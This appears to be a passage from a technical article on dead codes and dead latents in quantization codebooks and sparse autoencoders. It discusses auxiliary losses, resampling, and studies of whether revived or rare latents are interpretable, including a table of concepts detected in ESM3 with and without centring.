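The auxiliary loss does not transfer directly to an ordinary codebook, which represents each output with one code rather than a sum of codes. In the example of three codes on a line, the outputs were at 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6 and the living codes settled at 1.6 and 3.1, leaving errors of 0, −0.5 and 0.5. Training the dead code to match an error would move it to −0.5 or 0.5, far from every output. The loss would have to pull the dead code towards a badly represented output instead. In residual quantization, the errors are the right target for the next codebook in the stack, but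 not for dead codes in the current one.

Penalties for uneven use work poorly for sparse autoencoders, for the same reason as in language codebooks. Gao and colleagues found that the firing frequencies of their latents roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so common latents fired many times as often as rare ones. Anthropic's 2025 recipe equalises firing rates only at the start, so they can diverge during training.

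### Readable or merely active

A latent that fires again does not necessarily represent anything. Bricken and colleagues report, from evidence they call anecdotal, that almost none of their very rare latents were interpretable, while almost all of the more frequent ones were. Resampling increased the number of latents in the more frequent group, which suggests that at least some revived latents became useful.

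Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* shows that a dictionary with few dead latents can still be largely redundant. His autoencoder had no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Nearly all of these rare latents were near-duplicates that detected the same direction, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95% of them fired together.

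Simon and colleagues provide stronger measurements, using 187 known biological concepts. The table shows how many of these concepts at least one latent detected accurately in ESM3.

| Latents | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Having more living latents probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the team's training run on this layer, about 75% of latents died without centring. If the share was similar here, the uncentred dictionary of 8,192 had about 2,050 living latents, about as many as the centred dictionary of 2,048, but it detected 27 fewer concepts. Many of its living latents may have fired on nearly every input because they pointed towards the average. Centred latents also scored higher on a measure of how similar their strongest inputs were to each other.

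But centring prevents deaths at the start, so these results provide little evidence about latents that die and return. A direct test would record each latent's history during training, then compare revived latents with ones that never died, matched by how often they fire. People who do not know the histories would score the latents. Automated scores alone could mislead, because they favour simple latents. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights, its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the real model, largely because many of them fired on a single token.
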